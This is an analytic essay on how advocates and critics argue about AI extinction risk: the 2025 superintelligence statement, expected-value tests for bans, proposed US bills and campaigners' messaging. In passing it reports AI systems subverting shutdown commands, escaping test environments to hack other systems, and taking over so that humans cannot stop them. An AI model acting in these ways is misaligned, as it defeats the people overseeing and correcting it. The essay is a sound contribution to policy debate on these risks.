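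But respondents decided for themselves what was similarly severe, and people who later hear the figure may judge differently. The person in the earlier example gives extinction a 2 percent chance and disempowerment 8 percent. If they think the two are equally bad, they can treat the total as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction. If they think disempowerment is half as bad, the equivalent is 2 + 0.5 × 8, or 6 percent. At a tenth as bad it is 2.8 percent, and if they don't mind disempowerment at all it is 2 percent. Calling the total "a 10 percent chance of extinction" is harmless only for people who think the two are equally bad. For people who think disempowerment is less bad, it exaggerates the danger, and they can't tell from the wording that it depends on a value judgement they reject.

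Even people who consider the outcomes equally bad need to distinguish them when deciding what to do. Grace suggests that "extinction" may bring to mind different causes from "disempowerment". A government that fears an engineered plague can stockpile vaccines and tighten controls on laboratories. Neither measure would do much to stop companies, armies and ministries from gradually handing their decisions to AI until people could no longer take them back.

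## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

The 2023 extinction statement called on the world to treat AI as a priority but did not propose a policy. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad agreement among scientists that developers will build it "safely and controllably". More than 71,000 people have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

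A context paragraph above the statement cites concerns about "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", losses of freedom, dignity and control, national security, and "even potential human extinction". The word "potential" means that signatories commit only to the claim that extinction is possible, and somebody who worries mainly about jobs could sign in good conscience. Nate Soares also signed, though he would have written a different statement. Critics of AI risk messaging find it suspicious to combine such a modest claim about the danger with such an ambitious remedy.

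### Is a conditional prohibition a ban?

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, is among the signatories. "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," he said in the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*. He said it would only "require adequate safety measures", because the people developing this technology themselves see a significant chance that it will wipe out humanity.

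Others used the words he avoided. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the same press release that experts want to ban superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the proposal a moratorium, and Bloomberg Government used "ban" in the headline of *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

Russell has a case, since regulators forbid companies to sell a new medicine until trials show that it is acceptably safe, and people don't call this a ban on medicines. But his summary leaves out the second condition, public support. Even if every scientist agreed that a particular superintelligence would be safe, the prohibition would continue if the public didn't want it. The comparison with medicines also fails because a company can make and test a drug before approval, while the signatories want to prohibit development itself.

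His description is softer than the text, but it isn't a retreat, because he was not answering an objection and the press release prints the full statement, including the word "prohibition". Russell and Tegmark are also different people, and each can describe the statement in his own way.

Tegmark's use of the institute's opinion poll is harder to defend. He said 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". According to Hardin, the poll found that 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. The 95 percent seems to be everyone else, presumably including people with no opinion. Tegmark didn't need the larger number, because on the question closest to the statement, a clear majority of 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

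### What the pause letter did to the debate

Russell had reason to avoid the word "moratorium". In March 2023 the same institute had published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter caused an argument but did not slow the industry, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

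Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the letter did harm. He declined to sign it but was glad it existed, which he calls a mistake in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. For years, he writes, people have used the letter "as a club" against anybody who suggests that future AI might endanger us, assuming that such a person wanted a pause in 2023 or wants one now, when usually neither is true. This is close to what Chappell calls a schmotte-and-bailey, in which critics attribute the letter's demand (the bailey) to people with more moderate views.

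Mowshowitz considers the 2025 statement more prescriptive than the 2023 extinction statement but narrower than the 2023 pause letter, because it does not restrict ordinary AI. He signed it and reads it as forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under anything like present conditions. The statement's loudest critics don't expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they are right, he argues, any reasonable version of the prohibition would hardly affect AI development in that time.

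Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 statement in their proposal for a global halt, but their prohibition would take effect much sooner. They would forbid any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. They would also restrict research into better algorithms and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI systems, but the halt might last for decades.

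Both versions are possible readings of one short sentence. The definition of its central term, superintelligence, also varies. The context paragraph describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release has only "most". Someone could sign with Mowshowitz's narrow version in mind, and a campaigner could later cite that signature in support of the broad one. Scher and colleagues don't do this. They mention the signatures and then present their own plan as one form a prohibition could take.

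The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to this openness. He said that any detailed version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it would require a global body with essentially unchecked power. Scott Alexander replied that people can declare a shared goal first and work out the plan later, and he asked why the body Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners demanded an end to child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that restrictions on child labor are far easier to implement.

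The child labor comparison is a fair defense of signing a statement of principle, but it doesn't show that the principle can be implemented acceptably. People can oppose child labor without supporting every law against it.

### Whether drastic policy needs a strong claim

If only a high probability of doom could justify a prohibition, then anybody who argues for one from "potential" extinction would be relying on a claim they haven't defended. Many advocates say that a low probability is enough. Their argument has five steps:

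1. Without the policy, the probability of catastrophe is *p*.
2. The policy removes a share *r* of that probability.
3. The catastrophe would cause a loss *L*.
4. The policy has a cost *C*, which includes everything people give up because of it.
5. The policy is worth having only if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost.

In symbols, the condition is:

p × r × L > C

Suppose that the probability of extinction is 2 percent and that a policy would remove a tenth of it, leaving 1.8 percent. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the policy averts

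0.02 × 0.10 × 8.2 billion = 16.4 million expected deaths.

Someone who thinks humanity has a 98 percent chance of surviving can therefore have a serious reason to want a drastic policy. If they say so openly, they aren't relying on the near-certainty claim.

The calculation must also include the deaths that would occur because of the delay. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence, if it went well, would prevent one in twenty of those deaths. Each year of delay would then result in 3 million additional deaths. A five-year delay would result in 15 million, slightly fewer than the policy prevents, and a six-year delay would result in 18 million, slightly more.

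The next table instead gives the lowest probability of extinction at which a policy would break even, given the losses from a one-year delay, a ten-year delay, or a ten-year delay of AI that would have prevented half of all deaths.

| Share of the risk removed | Cost of 3 million lives | Cost of 30 million lives | Cost of 300 million lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.07% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 3.7% | 37% |
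| 1% | 3.7% | 37% | No probability is high enough |

The serious-risk claim is enough to justify a policy that has small drawbacks or works well. A policy that has large drawbacks and removes little of the risk needs something close to the likelihood claim. In the bottom right corner, even certain doom would not justify the policy. Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone can have a worse argument for a ban than someone who puts the chance at 2 percent, if the first person's ban wouldn't work.

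The possibility claim means only that *p* is above zero. With *r* at 10 percent, the policy could then avert anything from almost no expected deaths to 820 million, a range too wide for any government to compare with a cost. "AI could kill everyone, so we should ban it" and "nobody has shown that AI will kill everyone, so we shouldn't" both lack an estimate of *p*.

Finding the right *p* is hard because it has to be the probability without the policy. A commenter on an essay at AI as Normal Technology used an asteroid to explain the problem. If astronomers found one heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it. A forecaster who was sure they would succeed could put the chance of an impact near zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needs to prepare. With AI, even describing the situation without a policy is difficult, because companies already work on making their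 products controllable.

Meeting the condition also doesn't make a ban the best option. The ban that leads to 15 million deaths and averts 16.4 million expected deaths saves a net 1.4 million lives. A licensing system that removed only half as much of the risk but led to 1 million deaths would avert 8.2 million and save a net 7.2 million, so it would be better than the ban. At a probability of 10 percent, however, the ban would save a net 67 million lives and licensing only 40 million. The two are equal at about 3.4 percent. A low probability may therefore justify some action, but a campaigner who wants a ban instead of a milder policy has to defend a higher one.

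### Ten percent and the nuclear comparison

Scher and colleagues open with Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis, then ask how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were "only" 10 percent, a figure whose main source counts disempowerment as well as extinction. They answer that accepting such a risk would be wholly inconsistent with how societies manage other dangers. The nuclear industry, for example, takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

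Scher and colleagues state both the near-certainty claim and the 10 percent claim, and argue that the weaker one is enough. Moving from one to the other is therefore not a retreat, and a reader who rejects *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still has an argument to consider.

The nuclear comparison is a good reason to take a 10 percent risk very seriously, but a weaker reason for a halt, because many governments respond to nuclear risk by licensing and inspecting power stations while letting them run. Scher and colleagues accept that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but they think superintelligence is an exception because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align it. If so, a license would provide very little protection. In the formula's terms, they are claiming that *r* is close to zero for everything milder than a halt. Their case depends on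 this claim at least as much as on the 10 percent, and someone who thinks inspectors could catch most dangerous systems can accept their probability and still prefer licensing.

### If nobody can estimate the probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept much of the logic. They write that even a 1 percent risk would have drastic implications, and that governments would have to consider measures such as stopping AI development. They therefore think it is vital for people to understand how little support the risk estimates have.

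Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Another is to calculate the probability from a reliable model. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, but no such model exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

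A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk is reliable. They imagine two forecasters, one of whom always gives the true probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, even when the true probability is one in a million. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which is better. A forecaster could therefore overestimate the chance of extinction ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record on everything else.

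Actual estimates of extinction risk vary enough to change the decision. In the 2022 tournament that asked about extinction by 2100, the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. A policy that removes a tenth of the risk would avert about 2 million expected deaths at the bottom of that range and 98 million at the top. If the policy also results in 15 million deaths, it averts more than it causes only when the risk is above 1.8 percent. The median AI expert, at 3 percent, would therefore support it, while at least three quarters of the superforecasters, at 1 percent or less, would reject it, and nobody can show which group is right.

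Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal democracy cannot legitimately limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts AI has to justify the restriction to the people it disadvantages, and "some forecasters said 3 percent" is a poor justification, even if the forecasters turn out to be right.

In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman of Metaculus, a forecasting website, defended using probabilities. She argued that they let people check who consistently predicts AI progress well, and that they complement other tools such as scenario planning. Her argument holds for forecasts that come due within a few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favor, but it doesn't help much with forecasts of extinction, which nobody will be able to check.

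Aryeh Englander raised a more serious difficulty in a comment at AI Snake Oil, where the essay also appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, and Englander asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good across a range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. Englander agreed, but thought the policies should also do some good if the risk is high. This matters because a rule requiring companies to report accidents would be sensible at almost any level of risk, but might do very little to prevent a catastrophe that had a 20 percent chance of happening.

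In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, while supporters of the prohibition think it should fall on the companies. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained at the launch that nobody building these systems had asked humanity whether it agreed. Both sides appeal to consent, and the formula can't be used to settle their disagreement because it includes only outcomes.

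### If the ban adds to the danger

A ban could also fail, or make matters worse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal would give up useful AI and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. It would also open some routes to authoritarian power, though they think the present course opens more. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

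For a pause by one country, *r* might be close to zero. It could even be negative if the company that catches up is less careful than the one that stopped. The pause would then raise the probability of catastrophe, and a higher *p* would make it look worse. Until a campaigner has addressed this possibility, persuading people that doom is more likely doesn't strengthen the case for the pause.

Another worry is that this kind of reasoning could justify almost anything. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some people include everyone who might ever be born in the loss, *L*, which brings back the problem of Pascal's wager. The problem mostly goes away if *L* covers only people alive today. If the chance that aliens will exterminate us is one in a million and a defence program would remove a tenth of that risk, the program averts 820 expected deaths, which might justify building some telescopes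 but not forming a world government.

Advocates who count a prohibition's benefits to future generations also have to count its harms to them. A global enforcement body could turn into a permanent dictatorship, or the world could lack an AI that would have stopped a later pandemic from wiping everyone out. An accelerationist can put the pandemic risk into the same formula and conclude that development should go faster. The formula also leaves out rights. Under some estimates, imprisoning every AI researcher might pass the test, but most people would still refuse to do it.

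### What Congress is considering

Some American politicians now want more than the 2025 signatories asked for. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*, the bill covers AI systems that surpass human intelligence or could overthrow governments, as well as those with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* calls the "corporate death penalty".

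Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are completely right about present methods, their thesis supports a ban only until better methods exist. A permanent ban needs a further argument, either that no method will ever be safe enough or that people shouldn't build even a safe superintelligence. Ball nevertheless said he would have kept quiet if the 2025 statement had read "we shouldn't do this ever", because his concern was how research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe".

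Three other proposals had more detailed support by December 2026, and none would ban superintelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced AI, and allow the government to block dangerous models. The last column of the table is a judgement about what a supporter would have to defend, not something the sponsors have said.

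| Proposal | What sets it apart | Claim a supporter needs |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations do the testing, and there are no binding federal safety standards | AI could cause a catastrophe, and testing might reveal the danger in time |
| MONITOR Act | Companies need approval before they release an advanced model | A serious risk of grave harm, though not necessarily of extinction |
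| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside companies, and the regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow | The same, and for the limits on growth, a serious risk that people will lose control of AI that improves itself |

The weakest claim is enough to justify the FRONTIER Act's testing, which is fairly cheap and produces the missing evidence. Blocking a model requires a stronger justification, which officials would have to provide when they used that power, by showing that the particular model was dangerous. The other two would slow down companies whose models might turn out to be harmless, so their supporters have to show that the danger is large enough to justify the delay, though they don't need the likelihood claim any more than the Act's supporters do.

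The sponsors mostly argue at this level. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". She mentions public safety, infrastructure and national security, but not extinction. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act, said it would protect Americans from "catastrophic risk". He is not formally a sponsor of the revised version.

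Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, used stronger language in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), where he wrote that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind" for years. He singled out putting independent monitors inside AI companies as a promising remedy. He paired an alarming premise with a moderate policy, the reverse of what the 2025 signatories did.

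Don Beyer, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, signed the 2025 statement. His bill would not prohibit superintelligence, but Hashim and colleagues think the regulator could in effect ban fully automated AI research by using its power to limit growth and require human oversight. Beyer has publicly backed both the bill and the prohibition, and a legislator can want a prohibition but settle for a bill that might pass. This counts against the charge, which a critic might make, that the bill is the motte and the prohibition the bailey.

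Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. The delay would take little from the act's value if superintelligence is ten years away. But if it is one year away, only the emergency orders would be in force by then, and almost all of *r* would have to come from them.

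## How campaigners choose between the modest claim and the strong one

A campaigner can warn a senator about bioweapons and tell a podcast audience on the same day that everyone is going to die. Several campaigners have published strategy documents that give their reasons for choosing what to say. These documents can show whether a campaigner planned to win agreement to a modest claim and then use it to support a stronger one. They can't show a campaigner retreating to the modest claim, because that happens in response to an objection, and nobody is answering one in a strategy document.

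### MIRI's plan to shatter the window

Yudkowsky and Soares's organization, MIRI, published *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* on 29 May 2024. MIRI aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide. It mainly wanted to reach policymakers, their staff and their advisers, particularly those with national security experience. It also wanted to reach the public, because elected officials try to please voters, and technical specialists, because they would hold its arguments to a high standard.

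Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and stay inside the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without seeming extreme. MIRI answered that it wanted to "shatter" the window rather than shift it. It expected ordinary political bargaining to reduce most legislation to ineffective compromises. It thought politicians would pass strong enough laws only once they understood that building misaligned AI smarter than humans "will kill everyone, including their children".

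In the same document, MIRI also makes a "less dramatic request", that governments and AI companies install an "off-switch" so that they could shut everything down if they ever decided to. The off-switch resembles a motte, because somebody who puts the risk at a few percent could support it without wanting a shutdown now, and MIRI would not be satisfied with it alone. But MIRI makes this request in the same opening section as its call for a shutdown and presents it as an interim measure, so nobody who backs the switch can complain of being misled.

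The switch is also less modest than it sounds. According to a footnote, it includes international controls on computing power that are strong enough to halt any dangerous AI development. Governments would need to know who has the chips and have the authority to stop them running, which is much of what a shutdown requires. An opponent of a shutdown could reasonably oppose the switch too.

MIRI says that many people at other organizations agree with it in private, but in public "say the watered-down version of the message". This is weak evidence, because MIRI names nobody and was presenting itself as the candid alternative. If it is true, those people are hiding a strong claim, but they are not using a motte-and-bailey, because they never assert the strong claim in public and so have nothing to retreat from.

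The first commenter on the strategy thought extinction was less than 20 percent likely this century, and believed several people at MIRI put it above 80 percent without a global pause. They found MIRI's arguments informal and hard to pin down, and called it premature to shut down a field because of them. But they appreciated the strategy's honesty and could easily identify the conclusion they were rejecting.

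### What MIRI has changed since

The 2024 plan included a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference, and MIRI published both in 2025. In a fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2025) described a communications team of about seven people and a draft international agreement. It had also begun to ask what governments could do now, given "different levels of political will", extending the idea behind the off-switch. For 2026 it planned to produce less new material, help others warn their own audiences, and respond more to the news. By that autumn MIRI had launched AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis.

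In 2024 MIRI said it was not investing in protests, though some of its staff joined them as individuals. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026), Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco in March 2026, a month after he and Yudkowsky met Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices.

MIRI changed its products, channels and some of its audiences over eighteen months, but it did not soften its claim. The 2025 appeal quotes the near-certainty thesis from the book and calls the default outcome "lethal". A critic can call the claim overconfident, but these documents don't support the idea that MIRI leads with a modest claim and keeps the strong one for later.

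### Soares's case for courage

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, urges others to be as blunt, especially those who work in AI policy. At a dinner he describes, he encouraged the guests to tell an elected official what they really thought. The boldest claim anyone made was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that they had a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, starting in as little as three years.

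Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. By his account, the bill more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. One of its drafters thought that a slightly weaker version might have passed, but Soares blamed the bill's caution for its failure. Politicians took it for an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry, which he found natural because people who believed that everyone was about to die would hardly ask for annual reports.

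A commenter objected that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and asked which opponents it would have won over. Soares recalled saying at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he admitted this might be hindsight.

His argument also assumes that the bill's supporters shared his views, but someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3 percent can sincerely want annual reports. His evidence that bluntness works is mostly praise for the book. To his surprise, five of the seven or so national security professionals he approached praised it strongly. But he needs votes in Congress, and the members who praised the book privately would not endorse it publicly.

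In the comments, for example, Soares approved of telling someone that AI "is your most likely cause of death", if the speaker believes it. He disapproved of people whose real worry is superintelligence saying that we can all agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons, though the same words would be fine from someone whose main fear is terrorists.

He also criticized people who "retreat" to saying that even a very small chance of disaster deserves attention. He disliked talk of mitigating "extreme risks" because it "lets the speaker pretend the risks are tiny on Monday and large on Tuesday". Few critics of AI risk messaging have described the motte-and-bailey as well as he did, though he is a leading advocate of the near-certainty claim and was criticizing his own side.

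Courage in this sense doesn't require making the strongest claim. One commenter who rejects the book's thesis agreed with Soares about plain speaking, and suggested saying that there is a real way AI could cause an existential catastrophe and that society should do more about it. Another warned against acting as though a contentious belief were obvious, because listeners will feel they have no room to disagree. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to fake certainty.

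### Bringing the news back to extinction

In the same discussion, a reader who described himself as an outsider suggested that campaigners take a gentler approach, starting with job losses, deepfakes and the concentration of power, and moving on to extinction once people were listening.

A campaigner who spent about a year at PauseAI Global, which wants a halt to frontier AI development, had once expected recruits to come to worry about extinction, much as people who go vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral case. The campaigner then persuaded the organizers of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but it got no response. Media campaigns about copyright did little better.

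The campaigner now thinks everything PauseAI does should keep extinction "front-and-centre" and that current events should lead back to it. When PauseAI protested that Google DeepMind had broken commitments from an AI summit in Seoul, the protest's signs, speeches and comic sketch all gave extinction as a major reason to care.

A broken commitment is good evidence that voluntary commitments are weak, but it has almost no bearing on whether a superintelligence would kill people. Protesters still have to argue for that separately. They are not switching claims, though, because their signs mentioned extinction from the start.

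A PauseAI organizer estimates in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. The organizer still tries to keep the group's message to politicians and journalists on extinction. That choice is defensible as long as nobody assumes that everyone at a protest expects AI to kill them.

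### Starting with jobs, children and data centers

In its April 2026 article, Transformer argued for a broader movement. John Sherman, the president of the AI Risk Network, said his main concern was existential risk, but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants campaigners to seek out people worried about their children or about a data center behind the local school. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First called jobs, surveillance, children and data centers the "symptoms" of a disease, which he sees as unaccountable billionaires gathering enormous power.

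McCoy regards this as another view of the danger that existential-risk advocates have long described. The two dangers overlap but are not the same, because even a fully accountable company, or a government that every voter supports, could build a superintelligence with goals that nobody intended. People who join a campaign to restrain billionaires have not yet agreed to anything about misalignment.

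The commentator Anton Leicht opposes a popular movement for a related reason. He fears that AI safety will become an "omnicause" that takes up everyone's concerns and drops existential risk. He also says that demands that rally a crowd, such as moratoriums on data centers, don't necessarily make good policy. Transformer answers that existential risk already comes last among the public's concerns about AI, so campaigners who focus on it may need allies to be heard at all.

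Later in 2026, a technology founder who was new to AI safety argued that campaigners shouldn't lead with extinction. The best evidence for this is a randomized trial by the Social Change Lab, a research group, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of how willing they were to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14, the lowest score. The founder hoped that a parent worried about AI companions would come to understand why the systems are hard to make safe, and then see what that means beyond companions.

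The trial is much stronger evidence than one unsuccessful Facebook post, but it only shows which subjects make people want to act. The PauseAI campaigner found that people who act on one subject may not follow a campaign to another. For example, residents who defeat a data center to protect their town's water supply may give no further thought to superintelligence.

### Leading with less or hiding more

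Sherman leads with a modest claim and is open about his stronger one. A parent who joins him because of worries about chatbots can find out his views in a minute. Suppose instead that two lobbyists each tell a senator that AI could help terrorists make a pathogen, and ask for compulsory safety testing. One thinks a pathogen is the most likely disaster and puts the chance of an AI takeover at 2 percent. The other puts that chance at 90 percent and considers pathogens a minor concern by comparison.

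Neither lobbyist has said anything false, and the case for testing is equally good whoever makes it. But senators also use lobbyists to learn what well-informed people fear, and the second lobbyist has given this senator the wrong idea. If the senator asks, "Is that your biggest worry?", the first can truthfully say yes, while the second has to reveal the stronger belief or lie.

Even the second lobbyist hasn't used a motte-and-bailey yet. They would come closer if they returned a year later and said that the senator, having accepted that AI is a catastrophic risk, must now support a ban. Soares thinks that people who talk only about bioweapons also lose credibility they will need when they later say that everyone is on track to die.

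Which claim a campaigner presents first matters less than whether they argue separately for the second claim and whether a listener could have learned about it by asking.

### When different people make the two claims

One researcher may tell a committee that the risk is serious, while another writes that superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone. Each defends their own view, so neither has retreated to a weaker claim. But the public may see a single movement whose bolder members benefit from the respectability of the cautious ones.

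Shackel answers that people who profess the same doctrine can still be criticized together. He had in mind believers who advance the bailey while others give them cover by defending the motte.

The usual reply is that "AI safety" is the name of a field, like economics, and people in it disagree about the answers. The discussion under Soares's post supports this, since the participants disagreed even about whether they could share a slogan. Soares complained about his colleagues' "turf wars" over whether AI has a 25 percent or a 90 percent chance of killing us, and suggested that both camps say first that the situation is reckless and should stop. A commenter who argued from the 25 percent side refused, saying that some ways of stopping could make things much worse, and compared the slogan to Iranian leftists' confident demand for an end to the Shah's regime.

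Smaller groups can have a shared position. Soares, Yudkowsky and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, endorsed a policy article on MIRI's behalf in 2026, so a critic may hold all three to its claims. The signatories of the 2025 call for a prohibition are jointly answerable only for its one sentence, not for each other's reasons.

Individual campaigners can also defend the strong claim by citing people who accept only the modest one. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares says that Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers think "there's a real issue here". He suggests asking a dismissive listener what they know that these people don't. That is a fair reply to someone who dismisses the whole subject, but a bad one to someone who doubts that everyone will die, because most of those authorities have never said so. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate,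 told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", Semafor reported. Anyone who cites him as support for near certainty is arguing "Motte, therefore Bailey", because they are using his modest estimate to defend a much stronger claim.

### What Hubinger and Christiano said in late 2026

Responding to a colleague's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His next sentence was "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes both. He used "we" for the claim that extinction is possible, but gave the number as his own view without attributing it to the group. He also called the risk from existing models low, though GDN Online noted that he did not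 explain how later ones might wipe people out.

Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, opened a series of lectures in Toronto on 9 November by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the chance of a takeover in those three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

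A week later he told a podcast that the danger was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

| Speaker | Outcome | Period | Estimate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% | None stated |
| Christiano, 9 November | AI takeover | 3 years | About 50% | Development continues as fast as possible |
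| Christiano, 16 November | AI takeover | 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% | None stated, but "significantly more" if companies race without precautions |

Christiano's estimates of 50 percent and, a week later, 10 percent can both be right, because they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions. Somebody who heard only the numbers might think he had retreated. Yet even at the same pace of development, a 10 percent risk in the first year and a 44 percent risk over the next two would make the total risk about 50 percent, since the chance of escaping both is 0.9 × 0.56, or about 0.5. He had also said in Toronto that much of the risk was further out.

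He is also not obviously more pessimistic than Hubinger about extinction. If about 30 percent of takeovers would kill everyone, as Greenblatt estimates, a 50 percent chance of takeover means about a 15 percent chance of extinction, which fits Hubinger's "more than 10%".

Their remedies differ from MIRI's as well. Christiano, who stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thought might take six to twelve months. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, and wrote that the company is trying its best but does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. MIRI wants a worldwide shutdown. All of them are alarmed, but they do not share a doctrine that would let a critic treat them as one speaker.

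The press sometimes credits speakers with bolder claims than they made. Wells uses the subheading "AI will probably kill most of us" and attributes the claim to Christiano. In the passages Wells quotes, Christiano comes closest to this when he says that, for most people in the room, the most likely reason they will die is an AI accident. The most likely cause of death can have a probability well below 50 percent. Cancer is the leading cause in Canada and accounts for only about a quarter of deaths, so an AI accident could overtake it at 30 percent and still probably not happen.

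## The same charge against sceptics and accelerationists

People who doubt AI risk, or who want AI to develop faster, can use claims that few people would dispute the way some advocates use "AI could be dangerous". Such claims include that the future is hard to predict, that AI already does some harm, and that it could make many people richer. A sceptic who goes from "nobody knows what AI will do" to "so there is nothing to worry about" has skipped as much argument as an advocate who goes from "could" to "will". But accusing either of a motte-and-bailey requires the same evidence, including both claims in the speaker's own words and a retreat under challenge.

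### Abundance as a motte

In *Levels of Doom*, Vladimir Nesov describes a "successionist" who hopes for superintelligence for its own sake (the bailey) but may describe it to other people as a practical source of abundance and stability (the motte). Objecting that extinction would be terrible doesn't persuade the successionist, who thinks extinction is fairly unlikely and, in any case, beside the point.

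Chappell's first test suggests it would be better to ask people whether they would be satisfied if AI made everyone rich and humans stayed in charge. Those who only want cheap energy and new medicines would say yes.

Nesov names nobody, but the obvious candidate is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI company Extropic and posted as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes revealed his identity. He helped start effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", which advocates faster technological progress, especially in AI. He and a pseudonymous co-author published its manifesto, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). A commenter under the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* quotes its claim that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". It also counts Verdon among the movement's "post-humanists".

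The modest claim is also easy to find, though not in Verdon's own words. Adams and Hoffman (2024) introduced their interview with him, *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*, by calling growth, acceleration and progress e/acc's core pillars.

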